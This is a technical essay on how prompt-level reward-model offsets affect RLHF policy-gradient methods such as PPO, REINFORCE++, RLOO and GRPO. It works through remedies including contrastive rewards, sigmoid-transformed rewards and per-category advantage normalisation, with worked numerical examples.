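*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* explains why the expected reward is a safe baseline for natural policy gradient. Suppose the policy keeps drawing the same action. With positive rewards and no baseline, the probability of all other actions shrinks exponentially, so the policy may never try them again. With the expected reward as the baseline, that probability shrinks no faster than 1/t after t draws, which is slow enough that the policy is certain to try another action eventually. The variance of the update is unbounded with or without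 the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain the difference.

As the favoured action becomes nearly certain, the expected reward approaches that action's reward, so its advantage approaches zero and the updates slow down. With a positive residual offset d, the advantage approaches d instead, and the updates continue to favour the same action.

Plain policy-gradient steps also shrink because the score function of a nearly certain response is close to zero. *Beyond variance reduction* proves that plain policy gradient eventually finds the better of two actions, but in its experiments the policy could stay near the worse one for a long time. Even a good baseline doesn't guarantee quick recovery. In a simulation with 20 actions and very noisy rewards, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* started the policy with an 88% chance of choosing the second-best action. With the expected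 reward as the baseline, the policy took about eight million updates to move away from that action.

Large batches make lock-in less likely in RLHF, so it is most plausible for behaviours that few prompts in a batch exercise, especially when steps are large. The optimizer may also matter, because one that enlarges small gradients could partly undo the slowdown that occurs with plain policy-gradient steps.

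### Offset noise in the Adam optimizer

Schulman and colleagues recommend Adam as the usual optimizer for PPO. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running mean m of the gradient and a running mean v of its square. Apart from a start-up correction and a small constant, it changes the parameter by the learning rate η times m/√v. If the gradient has a steady mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average step is about

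ημ/√(μ² + σ²).

Offset noise increases σ but leaves μ unchanged, so it makes the average step smaller. With one response to the harmlessness prompt per update, the average step is η without the offset and 0.35η with it.

Larger batches reduce this effect by averaging out the noise. Suppose again that all harmlessness prompts share one parameter and a batch contains 1,024 responses.

| Harmless share | Harmless responses | Average step with the offset |
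|---|---|---|
| 50% | 512 | 0.99η |
| 10% | 102 | 0.90η |
| 1% | 10 | 0.52η |

The effect can also spread to other prompt categories. If harmlessness prompts add offset noise to a parameter that also helps the model answer mathematics questions, v rises for that parameter, and Adam then takes smaller steps on it even when the useful gradient comes from mathematics prompts.

The more realistic reward variances in the whitening section, 0.84 within a prompt and 2.05 between two equally common categories, give a rough estimate for shared parameters. If gradient noise is much larger than the mean gradient and proportional to the size of the advantages, offsets reduce Adam's average step to √(0.84/2.89), or 54% of its size without offsets, even when rewards are not whitened. Whitening causes about the same reduction, but combining it with Adam does not apply the reduction twice. A higher learning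 rate can restore the average step, but it also makes the noisy part of each step larger.

Adam can also introduce a bias at the start of training. On its first update, m/√v is +1 or −1 after the start-up correction, so the step depends only on the gradient's sign. With a single response to the harmlessness prompt, the offset makes the first step equally likely to go either way, so the average step is zero. Without the offset, every first step raises the probability of the better response.

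Limiting the norm of the whole gradient can have a similar effect. On the harmlessness prompt, the two possible gradients are −0.45 and +0.99. A maximum norm of 0.45 reduces the second to +0.45, so their average becomes zero. Like the figures for Adam, these are calculated from the update rule, not measured in a language model. The AdamW test by Park and colleagues measured the effect of probability-ratio clipping, not how extra reward noise changes the step size.

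### Which algorithms are exposed

REINFORCE++ is the most sensitive of these algorithms to prompt-level offsets because it combines PPO's clipping with a batch-mean baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues describe a plain REINFORCE that uses a running mean as its baseline and doesn't limit probability ratios. The offsets that remain after subtracting this baseline can still affect early draws and Adam's step sizes.

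PPO is sensitive to prompt-level reward offsets while its critic is still learning them, which takes longest for rare categories. Much of this sensitivity occurs early in training, when the policy may not yet have settled on one kind of answer and random sampling can have a larger effect.

Wu and colleagues list PPO's lack of invariance as a source of its instability, and the mechanisms described here could produce such instability.

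RLOO and GRPO are not exposed, because they leave no residual offset. Clipping can still alter their entropy through ordinary differences in reward.

REINFORCE++ nearly matched GRPO on chat requests despite its residual offsets, so these offsets may have little effect on overall quality in ordinary RLHF. However, the calculations predict larger effects in rare categories.

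## Removing the offset before the policy update

RLOO and GRPO cancel a prompt-level offset within the update, but they require sampling several responses to each prompt. Developers who use PPO or REINFORCE++ can remove the offset before the policy update by changing how the reward model is trained, correcting the score of each response, or rescaling the advantages of each category.

### Changing the reward model's training loss

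Ouyang and colleagues add a fairness term to the Bradley–Terry loss. For each training pair they take the gap between the chosen and the rejected reward, aᵢ = r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻), and measure how even the gaps are across n pairs. One version of the measure is

F = (Σᵢ aᵢ)² / Σᵢ aᵢ²,

which reaches its maximum, n, when all gaps are equal. Their fairness-regularised model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss minus αF, where α sets the weight of the term. Their fairness-coefficient model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss times F^γ. (Both factors are positive, so this product favours equal gaps only if γ is negative.)

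An offset cancels in F, as it does in the Bradley–Terry loss. In the example batch, the gaps are 0.87 and 1.08, so F/n is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, even though the category means are 2.865 apart. Lowering both harmless scores by another 100 would leave F/n at 0.99.

Yet the helpful and harmless scores of both fairness models are much closer together than the ordinary model's. The loss doesn't favor this, so it must be a side effect of training. Gaps vary far more between individual pairs than between category averages: using the standard deviations estimated earlier from the model's accuracy, F/n for individual pairs is only about 0.3. Training may even out the gaps by weakening the features that produce the largest ones, and those features may also affect the level of the scores. Alternatively, all scores may shrink together, which would make the two distributions look closer on a plot,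 but whitening would undo the change. The ratio of the category gap to the gap within a pair, about three for the ordinary model, would distinguish these two explanations.

The table gives the accuracy of the three reward models in percent.

| Test set | Bradley–Terry | Fairness regularisation | Fairness coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 74.38 | 73.49 | 74.30 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 73.23 | 73.62 | 73.62 |
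| Reward Bench, chat | 93.02 | 94.41 | 94.41 |
| Reward Bench, hard chat | 57.02 | 57.02 | 53.29 |
| Reward Bench, reasoning | 84.98 | 83.86 | 85.53 |
| Reward Bench, safety | 77.43 | 78.24 | 76.76 |

The fairness terms lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on hard chat prompts and by little elsewhere, but accuracy doesn't measure whether an offset has shrunk. In a second test, the fairness models selected better answers than the ordinary model from the same number of samples. Offsets don't affect this selection, so the improvement has another cause and isn't evidence that they shrank.

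A loss term can act on offsets only if it contains the rewards themselves. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes such a term among the methods it compares, adding a multiple of r(x, y⁺)² + r(x, y⁻)² to the loss. For a pair with mean m and gap a, this sum equals 2m² + a²/2, so the penalty pulls each prompt's mean reward towards zero and also shrinks the gap. For the harmless pair in the example, the sum is 44.6 with the original scores and would be 0.6 if the mean were zero and the gap still 1.08. The penalty can reduce prompt-level offsets only as far as the network learns to predict them. Prompts unlike the training data may keep their offsets.

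### A calibration method for a different bias

*CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also corrects reward models by adding a number to their scores, but it targets their tendency to overrate answers from particular language models. It compares reward scores with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The ratings of an overrated model O and a reference model R imply a probability P that O wins. *CHARM* fits one number Δ so that the average of σ(s_O + Δ − s_R) equals P, where s_O and s_R are the two models' reward scores on the same prompt. It then relabels the preferred answer in each pair using the corrected scores and fine-tunes the reward model on the new labels.

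A prompt-level offset cancels in s_O − s_R, so Δ does not measure it. Unlike an offset, Δ applies to only one of the two answers and can change which one wins. Overrating of this kind therefore changes the expected gradient under every algorithm, including RLOO and GRPO, whenever the policy can write in the overrated style.

Zhu and colleagues refined the method by having GPT-5 sort the prompts into six categories and fitting a separate Δ for each. On RM-Bench, a test of reward-model accuracy, the average score rose from 69.9 for the original model to 71.4 with a single Δ and 72.3 with six. Overrating therefore seems to vary by category, and their measure of it ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. The procedure does not push the six categories' average scores together, so a developer who needs to remove category offsets needs another method.

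### Subtracting the reward of a reference response

Correcting the scores after the reward model has been trained is simpler. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample k reference responses to every prompt from the starting policy, before reinforcement learning begins. The contrastive reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − (1/k) Σⱼ r(x, yⱼ),

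where y₁ to y_k are the references. Adding an offset changes nothing:

[r(x, y) + δ(x)] − (1/k) Σⱼ [r(x, yⱼ) + δ(x)] = r′(x, y).

The cancellation is exact for any k, even k = 1, and it happens before any baseline, whitening or clipping, so every later step gives the same result with or without the offset. This makes REINFORCE with a batch mean and a single response per prompt invariant to the offset. PPO also becomes invariant, and its critic no longer has to learn the offset. Prompts can still differ in the spread of their rewards, because the subtraction doesn't change the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt.

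With many reference responses sampled from the example batch's policy, the contrastive rewards are +0.435 and −0.435 for the helpfulness prompt and +0.54 and −0.54 for the harmlessness prompt. Their batch mean is zero, and all four advantages have the right sign.

A small k adds some noise. The mean of k references is about as noisy as an RLOO baseline computed from k other responses, but the program samples the references only once, so the error is the same each time the prompt appears. This error acts like a new prompt-level offset with a random sign and a modest size. In the example, its mean square is 0.24 with one reference and 0.05 with five, compared with 2.05 for the category gap under a batch-mean baseline. With the more realistic variance of 0.84 from the whitening section, it is 0.84 with one reference and 0.17 with five.

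The references also stay at the level of the starting policy while the trained policy improves. If the policy learned to give only the better responses, the contrastive rewards would average +0.435 and +0.54. Subtracting the batch mean would remove nearly all of this, leaving residuals of about ±0.05.

An error-prone reward model gives a smaller expected gradient whether or not a reference reward is subtracted. Shen and colleagues model a reward of 0 or 1 that is wrong with probability c₀ for a bad response and c₁ for a good one, and show that the expected contrastive reward is proportional to 1 − c₀ − c₁. They conclude that the subtraction, besides lowering variance, makes PPO rely less on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. But the raw reward already contains the same factor, since it averages c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)r* when the true reward is r*, and subtracting a reference doesn't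 change the expected gradient.

They tested the method with PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, training the HH-RLHF policy on helpful and harmless prompts together. The table shows the percentages from GPT-4's comparison of contrastive rewards with ordinary PPO.

| Test set | Contrastive wins | Tie | PPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 21.7 | 67.6 | 10.7 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 20.6 | 68.6 | 10.8 |
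| Summaries of Reddit posts | 39.0 | 49.0 | 12.0 |
| PKU safety data | 24.7 | 58.3 | 17.6 |

Human judges also favoured contrastive rewards on all four sets. However, the human figures for the helpful subset are identical to those for another comparison in the same table, so they are probably a copying error.

The lead is largest on the summaries, a single task, rather than on HH-RLHF, which mixes two categories. This suggests that category offsets were not PPO's main problem. Offsets that differ between individual posts could still explain some of the lead on summaries. Reward scaling could also explain some of it, because the program divided rewards by a running standard deviation. Subtracting references makes this standard deviation smaller, which would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward if the program scales only the reward.

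### Why a sigmoid must come after the subtraction

Fu and colleagues apply a sigmoid to the difference between the reward and a reference reward. They call the method Preference As Reward (PAR). With M references the new reward is

(1/M) Σₘ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that an annotator would prefer the response to the reference. One of the paper's three design principles is that the reward should depend on such a centred difference, because some prompts receive higher rewards regardless of response quality. The other two are that the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They are meant to limit reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being better.

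It matters whether the offset is removed before or after the reward is transformed. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transformation of a Bradley–Terry reward is sensitive to its arbitrary prompt-level offset. The table shows how a sigmoid changes the gap between the better and worse responses in the example batch. The last column uses each prompt's expected reward as the reference.

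| Prompt | Gap in raw reward | Sigmoid only | Reference subtracted, then sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.87 | 0.105 | 0.214 |
| Harmless | 1.08 | 0.010 | 0.264 |
| Harmless, offset removed | 1.08 | 0.131 | 0.264 |

Without the subtraction, both harmless scores fall on the flat lower end of the sigmoid, and the offset shrinks the gap between them by a factor of 13. The expected gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the offset changes what the policy learns on average and doesn't just add noise. A later baseline can't restore the gap, just as it can't after a floor on raw scores. Subtracting the reference before applying the sigmoid gives the same gap whether or not the reward model has an offset.

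PAR also gives every prompt the same average reward at the start of training. If the response and the reference are independent draws from the same policy, either is equally likely to score higher by any given margin. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the average reward is exactly ½ on every prompt, and a batch mean is a suitable baseline for all prompts. The sigmoid compresses large gaps but doesn't equalise the spread of different categories, and the harmless gap is still about 23% larger than the helpful one.

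An unlucky reference does more harm here than in the contrastive reward, where it only adds noise. Suppose a single harmless reference scores −9.15, far below both responses. The two responses then lie on the flat upper end of the sigmoid, the gap falls from 0.264 to 0.013, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt as long as this reference is used. Fu and colleagues nevertheless found that one reference per prompt was enough for good results, perhaps because such extremes are rare or similar prompts make up for them.

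The PAR paper compares PAR with seven other remedies for reward hacking, using PPO, two base models and two datasets, and reports win rates on AlpacaEval 2 at least 5 percentage points above the alternatives. A version that subtracted the reference rewards but left out the sigmoid did much worse than PAR. Both versions remove offsets equally well, so the comparison supports bounded rewards but doesn't measure what removing offsets contributes.

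Fu and colleagues initialised the PPO critic as a copy of the reward model. This normally helps because the critic's first predictions already include the offset, but subtracting references removes the offset only from the rewards, not from those predictions. On the harmlessness prompt, a copied critic would start near −4.69 while PAR's rewards average ½, which leaves a residual offset of about +5.2. Their critic probably corrected this quickly because its learning rate was about 17 times the policy's. A value head that starts near zero would avoid the problem.

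### Combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores

The subtraction is even more important when a developer adds up the scores of two reward models. Wang and colleagues start from a definition: a response is good in some respect if annotators would prefer it to a reference response in that respect. They want the policy to sample responses in proportion to their original probability times a power of the probability that they are good. With the KL-penalised objective, the reward that produces this policy is

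u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reference's reward. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and the response, the sum of the two transformed rewards is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects.

Summing raw rewards lets a high score in one respect make up for a low score in the other. In one example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 in both respects, while another beats it with probability 0.45 in one and 0.99 in the other. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both responses, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 (0.81/0.45).

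Now suppose that the harmlessness model scores every answer to this prompt 2.865 lower, and that the developer doesn't correct for it. If the lopsided response's harmlessness probability was 0.99 before the offset, it falls to 0.85 after the sigmoid, while the balanced response's falls from 0.90 to 0.34. Multiplying by the helpfulness probabilities gives 0.38 for the lopsided response and 0.31 for the balanced one, so the transformed reward now favours the lopsided response by a factor of 1.25. The offset has reversed the preference, although each reward model still ranks the two responses in the same order. In a sum of raw rewards, the same offset would only have added noise.

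Wang and colleagues choose a reference for each reward model. For harmlessness they use variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness they sample 64 responses to each prompt and use the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards. Both reference rewards include the prompt's offset, so subtracting them removes it. The percentile also determines where the transformed reward starts to level off. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on HH-RLHF prompts, summing the transformed rewards gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than summing the raw rewards at every strength of the KL penalty they tried. That result reflects the shape of the transformation as well as the removal of offsets.

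Using a fixed refusal as the baseline takes little compute, because the reward model scores it only once per prompt and the policy doesn't have to generate it. But it is a poor baseline for ordinary requests. An overall reward model would score a refusal to share a recipe far below the policy's usual answers, so subtracting the refusal's score would leave a large positive residual on that prompt, while the residual on a harmful request might be close to zero. The subtraction would replace the original offset with a new gap between ordinary and harmful requests.

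### A separate mean and standard deviation for each category

If a program knows the category of each prompt, it can normalise the categories separately. *AgentRL* (2025) describes this for language-model agents that train on several kinds of task at once. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as

A′ = (A − μ_c)/(σ_c + ε),

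where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of all token advantages from task c in the batch.

With one response per prompt and a batch-mean baseline, this rule removes category offsets, because adding the same number to every reward in a category changes neither the numerator nor σ_c. It also removes differences in spread between categories. If all responses are equally long, the advantages in the example batch become +1 and −1 for both prompts.

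Offsets that differ between prompts in the same category remain. If the nearly tied prompt from the earlier discussion of GRPO, with scores of −4.15 and −4.17, is added to the harmless category, the four harmless advantages are +0.59 and −1.73 for the original prompt and +0.59 and +0.55 for the new one. The worse response to the new prompt gets a positive advantage because both responses to that prompt score above the category average.

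AgentRL samples responses in groups, as does *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), which applies the same rule to agents that generate videos. Their group comparisons already remove every prompt-level offset, so the rule is needed only to equalise the spread of advantages across categories. But the rule also subtracts a mean taken over tokens, which can add an offset back. Suppose that in one category every group consists of a better response with 100 tokens and an advantage of +1, and a worse one with 300 tokens and an advantage of −1. The token mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so the advantages become +1.73 and −0.58. Subtracting the mean has raised the advantage of every token in the category by the same amount. In a large batch this shift is noise, like any residual offset, and clipping can act on it in the same way. Averaging over responses, or dividing without subtracting the mean again,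 avoids the shift.

Subtracting the category mean also works poorly for rare categories. If a batch contains only one response from a category, that response's reward equals the category mean, so its advantage is zero. With 64 responses per batch and a 1% share of harmlessness prompts, 87% of batches contain at most one response to a harmlessness prompt, so the policy would learn almost nothing from those prompts. With ten such responses in a batch of 1,024, including each response in its own mean reduces their expected gradient by about a tenth.

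Giving every category the same mean and variance also doesn't make the policy learn them all at the same speed. Hu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five agent tasks with AgentRL's normalisation. On some tasks the policy soon settled on nearly fixed behaviour, while on others it kept exploring, and its entropy sometimes jumped up again late in training.

### Which standard deviation to divide by

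A category's standard deviation can include or exclude the differences between its prompts. Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *GoLongRL*, argue for excluding them. They trained language models on nine kinds of task with long documents, each with its own reward, such as exact match for finding a fact or a ranking score for putting items in order. Like GRPO, their method subtracts the group mean, but it divides by

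σ_task = √(average of σ_x² over the task's prompts in the batch),

where σ_x is the standard deviation of the rewards for prompt x. They contrast this with QwenLong-L1.5, an earlier long-document model whose developers used the standard deviation of all rewards in a task.

Lv and colleagues start from the expected gradient on one prompt, E[(r − μ_x)s], where μ_x is the prompt's expected reward and s is the score function. Its squared length is at most E[(r − μ_x)²‖s‖²], which is proportional to the within-prompt reward variance σ_x² if the length of the score function varies little. Averaged over a task, the bound depends on the mean of σ_x², so dividing the advantages by the square root of that mean gives every task the same bound. The pooled variance of all rewards in the task is larger because it also includes the variance of μ_x between prompts. The bound excludes this between-prompt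 variance because subtracting the group mean has already removed each prompt's level. Lv and colleagues interpret it as differences in difficulty, but with a learned reward model it also contains the prompt-level offsets. The root mean square of the within-prompt standard deviations is therefore invariant to every prompt-level offset, while the pooled standard deviation is invariant only to offsets shared by the whole task.

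For example, suppose two harmlessness prompts each have the usual gap of 1.08, but all scores on the second are 2 points higher. The recommended denominator is the standard deviation within each prompt, 0.54, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Dividing by the pooled standard deviation of 1.14 instead gives +0.48 and −0.48, so the offset between the two prompts roughly halves the signal for the whole category.

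The argument is sound about the denominator but weaker about gradients. The denominator equalises only an upper limit on gradient size, and actual gradients can be far smaller. The multi-task experiment in the section on RLOO and GRPO found large differences in gradient size between tasks even after GRPO had rescaled their advantages. Lv and colleagues also say that graded rewards vary more than right-or-wrong rewards. Among rewards between 0 and 1 with the same mean, right-or-wrong rewards have the largest possible variance, so if graded rewards vary more, the difference must come from the tasks.

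The average size of the advantages varied least across the nine tasks with the paper's denominator. The standard deviation of the task averages, divided by their mean, was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for GRPO and 0.54 for Dr. GRPO. This confirms that the method equalises the size of the advantages across tasks, although its definition almost guarantees that result.

### The GoLongRL training result

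The complete method, TMN-Reweight, adds a second step that enlarges positive advantages and shrinks negative ones on hard prompts, and does the reverse on easy prompts. TMN-Reweight averaged 63.0 across six long-document benchmarks, compared with 62.2 for GRPO, using a 4-billion-parameter model, a random sample of 8,000 training examples and 16 responses per prompt.

The runs used the same data and other settings, so this comparison isolates how advantages are computed. It doesn't isolate the effect of the denominator, because no run used it without the reweighting. The scores depend a good deal on the reweighting, which estimates a prompt's difficulty by mixing the prompt's own mean reward with the task's mean. The average score was 61.3 with only the task's mean, 63.0 with 80% weight on the prompt's own mean, and 61.5 with only the prompt's own mean. The first and last of these are lower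 than GRPO's average. Nearly all of the 0.8-point gain in the average comes from one benchmark, CorpusQA, which rose by 4.5 points, while a retrieval benchmark fell by 2.0.

For the rarest tasks, the new denominator hardly differs from GRPO's. Two of the nine tasks supply only 120 of the 22,965 examples each, so a batch of 128 prompts usually contains at most one prompt from each. With a single prompt, σ_task is that prompt's own standard deviation, as in GRPO. A running average of σ_task over several batches would fix this.

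All the rewards came from fixed scoring rules, so the experiment had no reward-model offsets. With a learned reward model, the reweighting step would be sensitive to offsets because it counts the share of responses that score above the mixed mean. If the two responses to a harmlessness prompt differ by the usual 1.08 but average 3 points above the category mean, a mixed mean that gives the category 20% weight is 0.6 below the prompt's own mean, and both responses exceed it. The method would then treat the prompt as easy and multiply the better response's advantage by 0.61 and the worse one's by 1.65. If the responses averaged 3 points below the category mean, the two factors would swap. A developer who wants to keep the update invariant to offsets can use the denominator alone.

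### What the remedies cost

Normalising by category requires labels. Some datasets, such as HH-RLHF, include them, but real requests don't always fall into one category, and mislabelling a prompt can leave it with a larger offset than using no labels. If helpful and harmless prompts are equally common and a classifier labels 10% of the harmless ones as helpful, the mislabelled prompts enter a category whose mean reward is −2.09, which leaves them with a residual offset of −2.60. Subtracting a single batch mean, which needs no labels, would have left −1.43. Compared with a batch mean, normalising by category therefore helps the correctly labelled prompts but adds noise to the ambiguous requests that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

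Reference responses need no labels, but generating and scoring them takes compute. For 20,000 prompts, five references per prompt come to 100,000 responses, and the 64 per prompt that Wang and colleagues use for helpfulness come to 1.28 million. If the prompts are known beforehand, the program can generate the references before training and reuse them on each pass through the prompts. If training uses each prompt only once, RLOO is usually a better use of the same compute, because it also trains on the responses it compares. Contrastive rewards have no effect on an algorithm that already subtracts a group mean, because the subtraction cancels the reference's reward along with the offset.

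Dividing rewards by each category's standard deviation can discard useful information, much as GRPO does with near ties. If a reward model gives good and bad answers nearly the same score in some category, the division makes those small differences as large as the differences in other categories.

The level of reward may also carry information about how well the policy answers a category of prompts. Policy-gradient training on a fixed set of prompts doesn't benefit from this information, but a developer may want it to decide which prompts to collect more data on, or to notice when answers to one category are getting worse. After the subtraction, a policy that matches its starting point averages about zero on every category, however bad its answers are. Penalising squared rewards removes the level from the reward model itself, whereas a program that subtracts reference scores during policy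 training can still record the raw scores.
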